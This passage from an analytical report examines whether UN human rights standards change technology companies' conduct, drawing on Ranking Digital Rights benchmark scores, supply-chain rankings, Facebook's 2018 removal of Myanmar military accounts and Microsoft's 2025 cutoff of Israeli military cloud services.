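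*DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect*, by ACLJ, a conservative legal group that filed a brief supporting the government, presents the June decision as a victory for American sovereignty and for the President's constitutional power to defend allies. Albanese also faces a difficulty because she is an Italian who lives outside the United States, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Her supporters reply that the sanctions punish speech the government dislikes and also burden her daughter, an American citizen.

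The sanctions show that the US government thought the letters worth punishing, not that the letters changed any company's behaviour. The sanctions may make future letters less effective. An American company that wants to answer Albanese now has to consider whether its reply could count as a prohibited service, and a cautious lawyer might advise silence. Other Special Rapporteurs have also seen that writing to American companies can lead to sanctions.

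## Company scores on human rights benchmarks since 2015

A UN letter or listing usually concerns one company and one set of allegations. Benchmarks assess the same companies on the same questions every few years, whether or not they face allegations. If the Guiding Principles were gradually changing technology companies, the change would probably show up in these repeated scores.

The longest record of human rights scores for technology companies comes from Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit founded in 2013 that published its first index in 2015. The index draws on several standards, including the UN Guiding Principles and those of the Global Network Initiative. A company can score well on governance only if its disclosures at least match the Guiding Principles, so the governance score partly measures how closely a company claims to follow them.

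### How a policy becomes a score

Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes 58 indicators in three categories: governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. The indicators are divided into narrower questions, called elements, which together cover more than 300 aspects of company policy. A full answer earns 100 points, a partial answer 50 and no answer 0. An indicator's score is the average of its elements, and a company's total is the average of its indicators.

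Researchers count only what a company has made public by a cut-off date, which they announce well in advance. One team collects the evidence and a second checks it. Each company then sees its draft result and can object, but the score changes only if the company points to a public document. The researchers mostly read the policies that apply in a company's home market, so they judge Meta on its American privacy policy and Telenor, a Norwegian telephone company, on its services in Norway.

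The indicator on oversight, as Ranking Digital Rights (2020) sets it out, has six elements. Three ask whether the company discloses that its board, an executive and a management team oversee its effects on freedom of expression, and the other three ask the same about privacy. Suppose a company describes all three levels of oversight for privacy. For freedom of expression it names a responsible executive, mentions the board only vaguely and says nothing about managers. Its score is

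(100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 6 = 75.

A few of the 58 indicators apply only to telephone companies or only to online platforms, so each indicator that applies to a company is worth a little under two points of its total. A company that went from 0 to 75 on the oversight indicator would gain about 1.4 points overall. It could do so by publishing a fuller description of committees it already had, regardless of how many products those committees had blocked.

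The indicator on how companies assess the effects of government rules has eleven elements. Six cover whether the company assesses particular risks. The others cover whether it looks further when it finds a concern, whether senior people consider the results, whether the assessments are regular, and whether a qualified outsider vouches for them. None covers whether a company changed a product or left a market because of an assessment. Companies need not publish their findings, which may be sensitive. But a company gets no credit for assessments it does not disclose, as Ranking Digital Rights' *G4. Impact assessment* states explicitly for the 2019 edition.

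### Why ten years of scores do not form one series

Ranking Digital Rights' first index, published in 2015, ranked 16 companies on 31 indicators. The highest score was 65 per cent, and nearly half of the companies scored below 25 per cent. By 2019 the index covered 24 companies and used 35 indicators. In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights added questions about targeted advertising and algorithms. Most companies scored poorly on these, and most total scores fell.

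Alphabet's score fell from 65 per cent in 2017 to 49 in 2025 and Microsoft's from 62 to 50, according to *Ranking digital rights* (2025), a summary by Altiorem, a library of research for investors. The test became harder over that period, so these falls do not show that either company discloses less than it did in 2017. For the same reason, the rise in the score of Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, from 22 to 30 is more meaningful.

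The researchers also re-mark old answers when they refine their criteria. Telefónica, a Spanish telephone company, became slightly less open between 2022 and 2026, but its published total score stayed the same because corrections to earlier marks offset the decline. The safest comparisons are therefore 2022 to 2025 for platforms, where the indicators did not change and the researchers corrected for re-marking, and 2022 to 2026 for telephone companies.

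### Large platforms, 2022 to 2025

Microsoft led the 2025 edition with 50 per cent, the same score as in 2022, and for the third time running no company passed 50, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Ten of the 13 platforms scored in both years improved, but often by very little. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) lists gains of 0.9 points for Meta, 1.0 for South Korea's Kakao, 1.1 for the Russian search company Yandex and 1.2 for Amazon, each less than the value of a single indicator.

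Some improvements were to products, such as Meta making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, which prevents the company from reading the messages. Due diligence changed less. Alphabet was the only one of the 14 platforms to disclose any assessment of how its targeted advertising affects people's rights, and the researchers could not tell whether it was part of a regular process. Microsoft had not updated its report on its most serious human rights issues since 2017 (Ranking Digital Rights, *Executive Summary*, 2025). The 2025 edition covers policies in force on 1 August 2024, so Meta's score of 47 per cent does not reflect the rules on hateful speech that it loosened five months later.

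X's score fell by 14.6 points, the largest drop in the index's history, and the company went from first place to seventh. Its governance score fell by 48 points to 9, according to its profile by Ranking Digital Rights (2025). After Elon Musk took the company private, it stopped disclosing any formal oversight of its effects on expression and privacy. It published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023 and removed many of the reports Twitter had published since 2011. The new parent company made no commitment to human rights, although Jack Dorsey had endorsed human rights law on Twitter's behalf in 2018. X published a transparency report in September 2024, a month too late to be counted, so the score somewhat overstates the decline.

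Amazon, Apple and Meta, which are also American platforms, offer a rough comparison. They faced the same UN texts and much the same politics, and their scores on the same index moved by 1.2 points or less. The change of owner is the obvious explanation for the difference.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and the other privately held company in the 2025 edition, also did badly on governance. Neither company has to satisfy stock-market investors, who are among the main readers of governance reports. Two companies are too few to prove that investors make the difference, but the publicly traded Chinese companies improved on governance.

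### Chinese companies and their investors

Alibaba's governance score rose by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, Tencent's by nearly 15 and Baidu's by 11, the three largest gains in that category. Alibaba and Tencent made human rights commitments for the first time. Baidu described three levels of oversight and said it worked with outside experts on human rights due diligence.

Zhang (2025), in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, attributes the gains to pressure from investors and governments. In 2020 the Chinese government began a crackdown on its technology industry, and by August 2023 the largest companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value. From December 2021, American regulators threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges if they did not give regulators access to their audit records. In 2022 Sustainalytics, which rates companies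 for investors, downgraded Tencent and Baidu over their part in Chinese censorship, and investors then sold more than $1 billion of Tencent shares. The companies responded by bringing their disclosures closer to international standards.

This account rests on timing and motive, since Zhang does not quote anyone at the three companies. It is still more convincing than an explanation based on the UN text alone, because the Guiding Principles had existed since 2011 and Alibaba was still the least transparent platform on governance in 2022. The new disclosures match the steps the Principles recommend, so the Principles probably influenced what the companies chose to publish, as they did at FIFA. One possible link is Sustainalytics, which had helped Ranking Digital Rights develop its original method, but there is no evidence that it relied on the index when it downgraded the two companies.

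Chinese law had produced a similar gain earlier. Before the 2019 edition of the Ranking Digital Rights index, Baidu and Tencent disclosed nothing about how they handled data breaches. Chinese law required companies to inform users of breaches promptly, and Ranking Digital Rights found that in 2020 Alibaba and Baidu disclosed more about breaches than any other platform. That requirement suited the Chinese government, but openness about censorship does not. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) concluded that Chinese companies respond to pressure from investors, users and foreign governments, but only within limits set by China's legal and political system.

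The 2025 results fit that conclusion. All three companies still disclosed nothing about government demands to remove content or hand over user data. Baidu scored 38 per cent on governance, more than over half of the platforms, but 17 per cent on freedom of expression, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Baidu, Inc*. Baidu reported regular impact assessments without saying what they covered or what they found.

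### Telephone companies, 2022 to 2026

The June 2026 telecom edition shows the same split between companies' procedures and their disclosure about governments. The average score of the 12 companies rose from 29 to 34, and nine improved. For the first time, all 12 disclosed some kind of human rights impact or risk assessment, although Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) calls these disclosures very uneven in quality and depth. Telefónica stayed first with 57 per cent, followed by MTN of South Africa with 42 and América Móvil of Mexico with 41.

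Much of the progress was in governance. Axiata of Malaysia, Bharti Airtel of India, Ooredoo of Qatar and e& of the United Arab Emirates all gained at least ten points in that category, and e& gained more than 20. Ranking Digital Rights suggests that a 2023 European Union directive on sustainability reporting may have contributed, because it emphasises board oversight and risk management, the areas that improved most. But if the directive were the main cause, European companies should have gained the most, and their results were mixed. Orange, a French company, had the largest overall rise, at nearly nine points, but Telefónica and Vodafone declined, and Deutsche Telekom and Telenor made only limited progress. Companies that start with low scores can also gain points more easily, which could explain much of the pattern even if the directive had no effect.

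The 12 companies together disclosed less about network shutdowns, in which a government orders a company to cut off or slow the internet, than they had four years earlier. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 2025, a record. Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many shutdown demands they received, according to Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*. América Móvil published less than before about which authorities gave the orders, though its disclosures on government demands had otherwise improved greatly.

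The two trends are compatible because the disclosures carry different risks. A company risks little by describing its board's oversight of human rights, but if it publishes a government's shutdown orders, it may break the law or lose the licence its business depends on. Telephone companies also say that defying such governments would put their staff and equipment at risk. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities removed the chief executive of Irancell, MTN's Iranian affiliate, for delays in carrying out a shutdown order.

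In 2022, four of the 12 companies belonged to the Global Network Initiative, which checks some of this in private. Vodafone and MTN have also since left, and only Orange and Telenor remain. Members must undergo periodic independent assessments, and they can share with campaigners information they consider too risky to publish. The two departures therefore removed scrutiny that a score based on public documents cannot replace.

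### Scores for supply chains

KnowTheChain, a project of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, scores technology companies on forced labour among the workers who make their products. Its questions cover recruitment, purchasing, monitoring and workers' right to organise. In its newest edition, KnowTheChain (2025) gave 45 of the largest technology companies an average score of 20 out of 100. Only three scored above 50, including Samsung (61) and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (53).

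KnowTheChain's *Ranking of 40 ICT companies on efforts to address forced labour* describes an earlier edition in which the average score was 32 and Intel led with 75. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Information and communications technology* reports a median of 14 across 60 companies in 2022. These scores are hard to compare because the number of companies changed with each edition, and a longer list tends to bring in smaller companies with less to report. A few high scorers can also pull an average well above the median. In 2022 the industry did worst on purchasing practices and on giving workers a voice. Better purchasing costs more than a new policy because it may mean paying suppliers more or allowing them more time.

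Samsung ranked first in KnowTheChain's 2025 edition but twelfth of 14 in that year's platform index, scoring 28 per cent. It may do much more for factory workers than for phone users, or it may only publish more about factories, which its customers and investors have been asking about for longer. Either way, a company's general reputation for respecting human rights is a poor guide to how it handles a particular risk.

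The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark also treats technology mainly as a manufacturing industry. It scored electronics makers, among other companies, in 2020 and returned to the sector in 2022. Like KnowTheChain, it concentrates on workers and suppliers, so neither benchmark would show a change in how a platform moderates posts or answers a government's request for user data.

### When scoring is also a form of pressure

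Benchmarks are meant to change the companies they measure, and Ranking Digital Rights ends each company's profile with recommendations. It also publishes its questions in advance, so a company can gain points by adding the missing statements to its next annual report. Alibaba and Baidu gave the researchers feedback for the first time in the 2025 round, and both companies' scores rose. They may have changed their procedures, learned which descriptions earn points, or pointed out documents that the researchers would otherwise have missed. Scorecards of AI companies' safety commitments have the same problem, since a higher score may not reflect a change in conduct.

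Investors also use the scores, which lets the Guiding Principles influence companies indirectly. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, whose members manage nearly $12 trillion, has drawn on the index in talks with 21 technology companies. In 2021 it organised a statement on digital rights from 176 institutional investors, according to its *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025). The large American platforms barely improved over the next few years. The Chinese companies improved much more after investors had sold shares in them, which suggests that the prospect of losing capital has more effect than a request to improve.

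The campaign group Access Now (2025) wrote to all 14 platforms with a recommendation taken from the index, and by 20 October only Meta and Microsoft had replied, a lower response rate than UN experts get from companies. Meta mostly explained the complaint routes it already had. Microsoft promised to publish a summary of an outside review of its human rights risks.

The index has no control group, because every company on it is large and well known and the Guiding Principles apply to all of them. It also has no earlier baseline, because scoring began four years after the Council endorsed the Principles. ByteDance, first scored in 2025, is the closest to an outsider. It received 43 per cent, while the other 13 platforms, most of which had been on the index since 2015 or 2017, averaged about 38. ByteDance could have read the published questions, and it had strong reasons to look open, including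 European transparency rules and the threat of a ban in the United States. Still, a newcomer's above-average score makes it hard to credit repeated scoring with much of what the other companies disclose.

### Whether scores track conduct

A direct test would compare companies' scores with something they do, such as the share of government demands they obey. Few companies publish such figures, and those that do earn points for it, so any sample would consist mostly of companies with good scores. The remaining evidence comes from individual cases in which outsiders learned about a company's conduct from courts, regulators or leaks.

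| Company and edition | Total | Governance | Freedom of expression | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTN, 2026 | 42 | 67 | 35 | 37 |
| Telenor, 2026 | 38 | 66 | 31 | 33 |
| X, 2025 | 40 | 9 | 49 | 44 |
| Baidu, 2025 | 33 | 38 | 17 | 41 |

X ranked second of the 14 platforms on freedom of expression, because it still published clear rules on content and explained how it handled government demands. Yet in the six months after Musk bought it, X complied in full with 80 per cent of government demands for censorship and user data, up from 50 per cent the year before. Its governance score reflected the dismantling of its oversight, but its freedom of expression score would have misled a user worried about censorship.

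Telenor came third among the telephone companies on governance. After Myanmar's military seized power in 2021, Telenor gave the junta call logs and location data on suspected opponents, which it admitted in 2026 in response to legal action. Activists say the data led to arrests and executions. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telenor ASA* (2026) records that in 2024 Norway's National Contact Point for the OECD guidelines found that Telenor had breached due diligence standards in Myanmar. The governance score is based on group policies, which the researchers read alongside Telenor's services in Norway rather than Myanmar.

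MTN received a near-perfect mark for explaining how it handles government demands for data. But its reports leave out Irancell because, MTN says, it owns only 49 per cent of the company. MTN's first transparency report included Iran, by far the largest source of such demands, but MTN later replaced it with a version that omitted those figures. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *MTN Group Limited* (2026), the 2026 score also includes credit for MTN's membership of the Global Network Initiative, which ended after the cut-off date. Press coverage left out most of these qualifications. tech.africa's *MTN ranks second worldwide on digital rights index* (2026) called MTN the second-best company in the world for protecting digital rights, though it ranked second of 12 telephone companies, with 42 points out of 100. Ndiwalana, who works for Ranking Digital Rights, concedes that transparency scores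 can mislead readers who lack context.

Low scores sometimes match conduct better than high scores do. Ooredoo came last in 2026, a year after it blocked the gaming platform Roblox in Qatar under an unpublished government directive. These cases show that a company can rank near the top on governance and still fail the people most at risk. They came to light because something went wrong, however, so they cannot show how often scores and conduct agree.

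Results on individual indicators can reveal more than total scores. In 2026 the researchers pointed out that Telenor had not updated its published assessments of legal risks in each country since 2017, four years before the coup in Myanmar. The coup brought the kind of risk those assessments cover, but the gap affected only one of the dozens of indicators behind Telenor's score.

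## Two cases of action: Facebook in Myanmar and Microsoft in Israel

Individual decisions test conduct more directly than scores do. Telenor's governance score, for example, could not have shown that the company had given Myanmar's army data on suspected opponents. Two technology companies have withdrawn services from an army after UN investigators or experts criticised the companies. Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to Myanmar's army in August 2018, and Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025. Both companies explained their decisions publicly and the press followed events closely, so it is possible to check what happened first, what reasons each company gave, what similar companies did and whether the change lasted.

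### Years of warnings in Myanmar

In mid-2018 about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, although the company had no office or staff in the country, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). For most of them Facebook was the internet. Nationalist monks and the army used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began an operation that drove some 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide in that operation, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026).

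A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, describes how little came of the concerns that local organisations had been raising with Facebook since 2012. Facebook first sent staff to Myanmar in 2014, after a rumour on the site had set off deadly riots in Mandalay. From then until 2018, staff visited twice a year and Facebook managed its Myanmar operations from Australia. Myanmar groups briefed the company in person at least five times at its Californian headquarters and urged it to hire people who knew the country. In early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, according to Reuters. Facebook's early bulk removals were crude. In May 2017 it took down large numbers of posts containing "kalar", a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent that is also part of the Burmese words for chickpea and chair.

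UN criticism sharpened on 12 March 2018, more than six months after the operation began. Marzuki Darusman, who headed the UN's fact-finding mission, called social media's role "determining", according to TRT World's *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis* (2018). Yanghee Lee, the Special Rapporteur on Myanmar, said she feared that Facebook had "turned into a beast". Facebook had already begun to act against some prominent users, but the generals kept their accounts for another five months. It had recently suspended Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim messages, according to Global Issues' *Rohingya Crisis May Be Genocide, UN Officials Say* (2018).

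In April a group of Myanmar organisations wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's failings, and he told US senators the same month that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. One person BSR interviewed believed that Facebook "only started to take real action" after the letter attracted attention. Lee's remark had already been in the news for weeks, so the interviewee may have underrated the UN's part. Local groups had made the same complaints for years with little result, but by spring 2018 the press, US politicians and the UN were making them too.

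The press kept up the pressure on Facebook that summer. On 15 August, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) reported that Reuters had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Most were still online in early August. One, from December 2013, urged people to fight them as Hitler had fought the Jews. The next day Facebook admitted in an update that it had been too slow. According to Global Voices, an international network of writers, Facebook said it had had more than 60 Burmese-language reviewers in June and would have at least 100 by the end of the year.

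### The removal of 27 August 2018

The fact-finding mission published the *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (UN Human Rights Council, 2018) twelve days after the Reuters investigation. The mission named six commanders, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, as priorities for investigation and prosecution. It called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though it said the response had improved in recent months. It asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply figures on hate speech for Myanmar.

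Facebook deleted the army's accounts "just minutes after" the UN report's release, according to *Facebook removes accounts linked to Myanmar’s military*, a Guardian report in The Irish Times. The company's announcement is now dated 28 August, but Jamieson and Whittaker (2018) reported both the bans and the UN report on 27 August in *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'*. Facebook removed 18 Facebook accounts, one Instagram account and 52 pages, which almost 12 million people followed. It gave two different reasons, and it removed more military pages later that year, according to the announcement and its updates (Facebook, 2018).

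| Date in 2018 | Pages | Facebook accounts | Instagram accounts | Facebook's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August | 6 | 6 | 1 | Connected to 20 banned people and organisations, many of which international experts had tied to serious abuses |
| 27 August | 46 | 12 | 0 | Posed as independent pages to spread the army's messages |
| 15 October | 13 | 10 | 0 | Secretly linked to the army |
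| 18 December | 425 | 135 | 15 | Secretly linked to the army |

Facebook cited the mission by name, as the most recent of the "international experts" who had found evidence against many of the 20. Process tracers look for this kind of evidence, a citation in the announcement of the decision itself. The contrast with March also supports the view that the report influenced Facebook. Lee's language was harsher than the mission's, but neither she nor Darusman had led Facebook to ban a general. The August report named people who, in the mission's view, should face trial for genocide, so Facebook could remove the head of a country's army without relying only on its own judgement.

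The speed also suggests that Facebook had prepared. It could not have chosen 20 targets and traced a network of disguised pages in a few minutes, and the mission's published list had only six names. Facebook must have known the report was coming and may have been waiting for it. The report therefore probably determined when Facebook acted and gave it a public justification, but Facebook had already begun the work.

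The mission's findings directly explain only 13 of the 71 removals that day. Facebook attributed the other 58 to its own investigation of pages that concealed who ran them. The October round of removals followed a tip from the New York Times about celebrity and entertainment pages that carried army propaganda. The December round, the largest, came from Facebook's continuing investigations.

Facebook kept its ban on the commanders and, in February 2021, after the army seized power, extended it to the army's remaining pages and to advertising by companies the army controlled, using a 2019 report by the same UN mission to identify those companies. This was more than two years after the first announcement, so Facebook is unlikely to have cited the UN only to get through a week of bad press.

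Facebook's lack of staff in Myanmar had made it slow to understand the country, but may also have made the ban easier. BSR doubted that Facebook could have acted against the army if employees had been living there, because the army could have threatened them or seized equipment. Most of the people BSR consulted still wanted a local office, but after the ban BSR recommended postponing one.

### What the impact assessment changed

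Facebook had hired BSR to do a human rights impact assessment in Myanmar, and BSR began work in May 2018, after the spring's criticism but before the mission's report. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept control of the text. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. They ranked possible harms by severity, as the Guiding Principles recommend, and then considered how likely each harm was, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much leverage the company had.

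This was a real change in procedure, but it came more than five years after the first warnings. The Toda Peace Institute found no sign that Facebook had done anything similar in Myanmar before.

Facebook published the assessment on 5 November. In the announcement, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that it had not been doing enough before 2018. He reported that Facebook now had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, or about one for every 200,000 users. Neither the assessment nor the mission's August report can have started this expansion, because Zuckerberg had promised it in April and more than 60 reviewers were at work by June. BSR recommended that Facebook continue the expansion.

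Warofka also gave figures for enforcement in Myanmar, which both the mission and BSR had wanted. In the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech and found 63 per cent of them before any user reported them, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017. The Toda Peace Institute worked out what the earlier share implied. If Facebook had been removing posts at the same rate then, it would have found

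(64,000 ÷ 3) × 0.13 ≈ 2,800

a month by itself, in a country of 20 million users. The improvement was large, but these figures count what Facebook caught and leave out what it missed. Global Witness and three other groups said in a later joint statement, while a complaint by Rohingya refugees was pending, that an investigation had found Facebook still failing to detect hate speech in Burmese.

Facebook later made some of the changes BSR recommended. BSR wanted the company to adopt a separate human rights policy. Kaye had given similar advice that spring, and the mission's longer report asked platforms in Myanmar to base moderation on human rights law, with the business and human rights principles as a baseline, according to Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. Warofka replied to BSR's recommendation that the company was looking into it, and Facebook adopted a policy in March 2021. That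 policy fits all three sets of advice, so it can't be credited to any one of them.

BSR also advised Facebook to give evidence to international investigators. Facebook had been preserving data from the removed accounts since August 2018, and in August 2020 it began giving some of that data to the UN body that collects evidence on crimes in Myanmar. Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* says that BSR's recommendations informed "significant investments" in moderation, products and human rights governance, but does not say which.

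Warofka's update left at least one of BSR's recommendations unanswered. Facebook defined terrorist organisations as non-governmental groups, so the definition could cover the ethnic armed groups fighting Myanmar's army but not the army itself, which the mission accused of genocide. BSR advised narrowing the definition, drawing on the work of the Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism.

The mission had asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook had led to discrimination and violence, but the BSR assessment did not provide one. BSR stated that it was not conducting a fact-finding mission or an audit, and that judging whether Facebook's policies worked was outside its scope. It wrote that the relationship between posts and violence was "not fully understood". *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris,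 criticised the assessment for sidestepping the difficult questions the mission had raised. Due diligence mostly aims to prevent future harm, so a company can carefully follow the procedure in the Guiding Principles without answering the main question about its past.

### The Rohingya claims for remedy

Whether Facebook owed the Rohingya a remedy depended on how it was connected to the harm. BSR concluded that Facebook was "directly linked" to the security risks BSR identified, through users who broke Facebook's rules, but did not cause or contribute to them. A direct link carries no duty of remedy. BSR applied this classification to future risks and did not openly address past harm to the Rohingya, as Amnesty International pointed out. BSR recommended helping local groups tell victims about opportunities for remedy, but did not recommend that Facebook provide one.

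Ruggie took a stricter view in 2018. He distinguished getting serious cases wrong once or twice from "persistent refusal to substantially change", which he argued made it inescapable that a company had contributed. On this reasoning, the warnings Facebook received from 2012 onwards matter a great deal. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm because its algorithms had promoted posts that incited violence. If choosing which posts to promote counts as the company's own conduct, BSR's classification is hard to defend. If Facebook only carried what its users wrote, the classification is more plausible, though the years of ignored warnings still count against the company. BSR also warned against overstating Facebook's role when Myanmar's government and army were chiefly responsible.

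Refugees in the camps in Bangladesh asked Meta to fund a $1 million education project, and Meta refused, according to Amnesty International's *Seven years later, the Rohingya people are still suffering* (2024). The company treated such requests as appeals for philanthropy. Facebook made a profit of $15.9 billion in 2017, or $1 million in a little over half an hour. In December 2021 a group of the refugees complained to Ireland's National Contact Point under the OECD guidelines, partly because they feared that the children could not wait for a long lawsuit. The complaint moved to the US contact point on 1 June 2022, according to OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups. In August 2024 Amnesty still counted at least three active requests for remedy.

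American courts have not helped the Rohingya so far. Refugees filed a class action against Meta in 2021, seeking $150 billion, but a judge dismissed it because they had sued too late (Courthouse News, *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*). On 28 April 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal on the different ground that US law protects online services from liability for what their users post (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence*, 2026). According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the lower court had not mentioned that law. The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request.

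The International Court of Justice could not hold Facebook liable because it has no jurisdiction over companies. According to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026), the judges ruled on Myanmar by nine votes to six and described how the army had used Facebook, but said almost nothing about the company's responsibility. UN criticism helped to get the generals off Facebook a year after most of the refugees had fled, but it has not yet produced a remedy for them.

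### Microsoft's first inquiry

Microsoft faced a similar accusation, though its connection was less direct because it supplied storage and software rather than a public platform. In early 2025 journalists reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service and AI products in the war in Gaza, and Microsoft employees protested. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

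A few weeks later Francesca Albanese named Microsoft in her report to the Human Rights Council, but Microsoft did not announce another inquiry. On 6 August The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. The system could take in millions of calls a day. According to leaked Microsoft documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

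Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, because the story had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September the company announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the ministry's data, because the company promises customers privacy. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, which included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft must have held at least some of these records in May, but its staff may not have known what to look for, or the people who did know may have kept quiet. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, suggests in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that Israeli employees had concealed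 information, and says the first review failed partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least.

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left after an investigation by global management, and several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. Microsoft temporarily put the subsidiary under Microsoft France. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the main question was whether the Israeli staff had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft did not publicly connect the departures with the investigation.

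### What prompted Microsoft to act

Albanese's report could have had some influence on Microsoft's second review, which came later. But the report had been public for at least four weeks when The Guardian's story appeared, and Microsoft opened the review nine days after the story. The story's allegations were also specific enough for Microsoft to check against its records.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft also says it acted on press reports and on concerns from employees, shareholders and members of the public. It does not mention Albanese's report. This weakens the case for UN influence but does not rule it out. Microsoft had a reason not to credit Albanese, who was under US sanctions for most of the period, and her report could have reached the company through the employees and shareholders who raised concerns. But nothing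 in the published record shows that it did, whereas Microsoft said it opened its second review because of The Guardian's reporting.

Other observers also credit people outside the UN, but they disagree about which ones. IHRB argues that outside journalism and the legal review triggered the decision, rather than internal criticism. EFF, an American digital rights group, credits journalists, workers and campaigners together. EFF's account is more convincing because Microsoft was already answering employees' concerns in May 2025, before the August date IHRB gives for the first allegations. The journalists also had leaked Microsoft documents, so at least some of their information must have come from inside the company.

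Albanese named Microsoft, Amazon and Google in the same report, and the Guiding Principles apply to all three. Yet according to EFF, neither Amazon nor Google has responded as Microsoft did. The Guardian's evidence was about Microsoft, which explains much of the difference. Differences in legal exposure may explain some of the rest. Amazon and Google supply the Israeli government through Project Nimbus, a contract under which they built data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft had no such contract and had stored the military's data in Europe. IHRB reports that the risk of action under European privacy law alarmed the company. That concern could have led Microsoft to cut off the same services without any UN report or guidance.

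Microsoft describes its human rights programme as aligned with the Guiding Principles and uses their vocabulary of causing, contributing to and being linked to harm. But it cited its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, as its reason for disabling the services. Because the ministry had agreed to those terms, Microsoft could act on a breach of contract and avoid a dispute over human rights law. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied. The Guiding Principles may have helped shape such terms over the years, since companies draw partly on their human rights policies when writing them, but Microsoft has not said so.

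Microsoft has also not said publicly whether, under the Principles, it contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. It describes its dealings with the ministry as a "standard commercial relationship", which would suggest it was at most linked to the surveillance. But IHRB, citing The Guardian, reports that Microsoft engineers in Israel worked directly with Unit 8200 to adapt Azure to its needs, and that the company provided an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support to military intelligence during the war. If that is right, Microsoft is much closer to contributing to the harm and would owe the people whose calls the unit recorded a remedy, which Microsoft's summary does not discuss.

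### The measures of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft announced that the inquiry was complete and that it would make changes in five areas (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). It is strengthening its review of national security contracts before it signs them. It will look more closely at employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. It will review its acceptable use rules periodically, especially when a project or the political situation changes. Employees will get more guidance on those rules, and they can now report concerns about technology anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

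Two of the measures address weaknesses that the case exposed. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military project is for but be forbidden to tell managers abroad, so headquarters could review a contract properly and still misunderstand it. Reviewing contracts after they begin matters because Unit 8200 had reportedly used Azure for three years before the story appeared. Microsoft already described its due diligence as continuous, but it had not found the problem itself.

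These are changes in procedure, and Microsoft had completed only some of them by June. It said that work on contract reviews was well under way and the reporting channel was open, but that it was still "taking a closer look" at security clearances. None of the measures specifies when Microsoft would have to refuse a customer, and outsiders cannot know how many contracts the new review stops unless Microsoft publishes the number. The company has promised updates in its annual human rights report.

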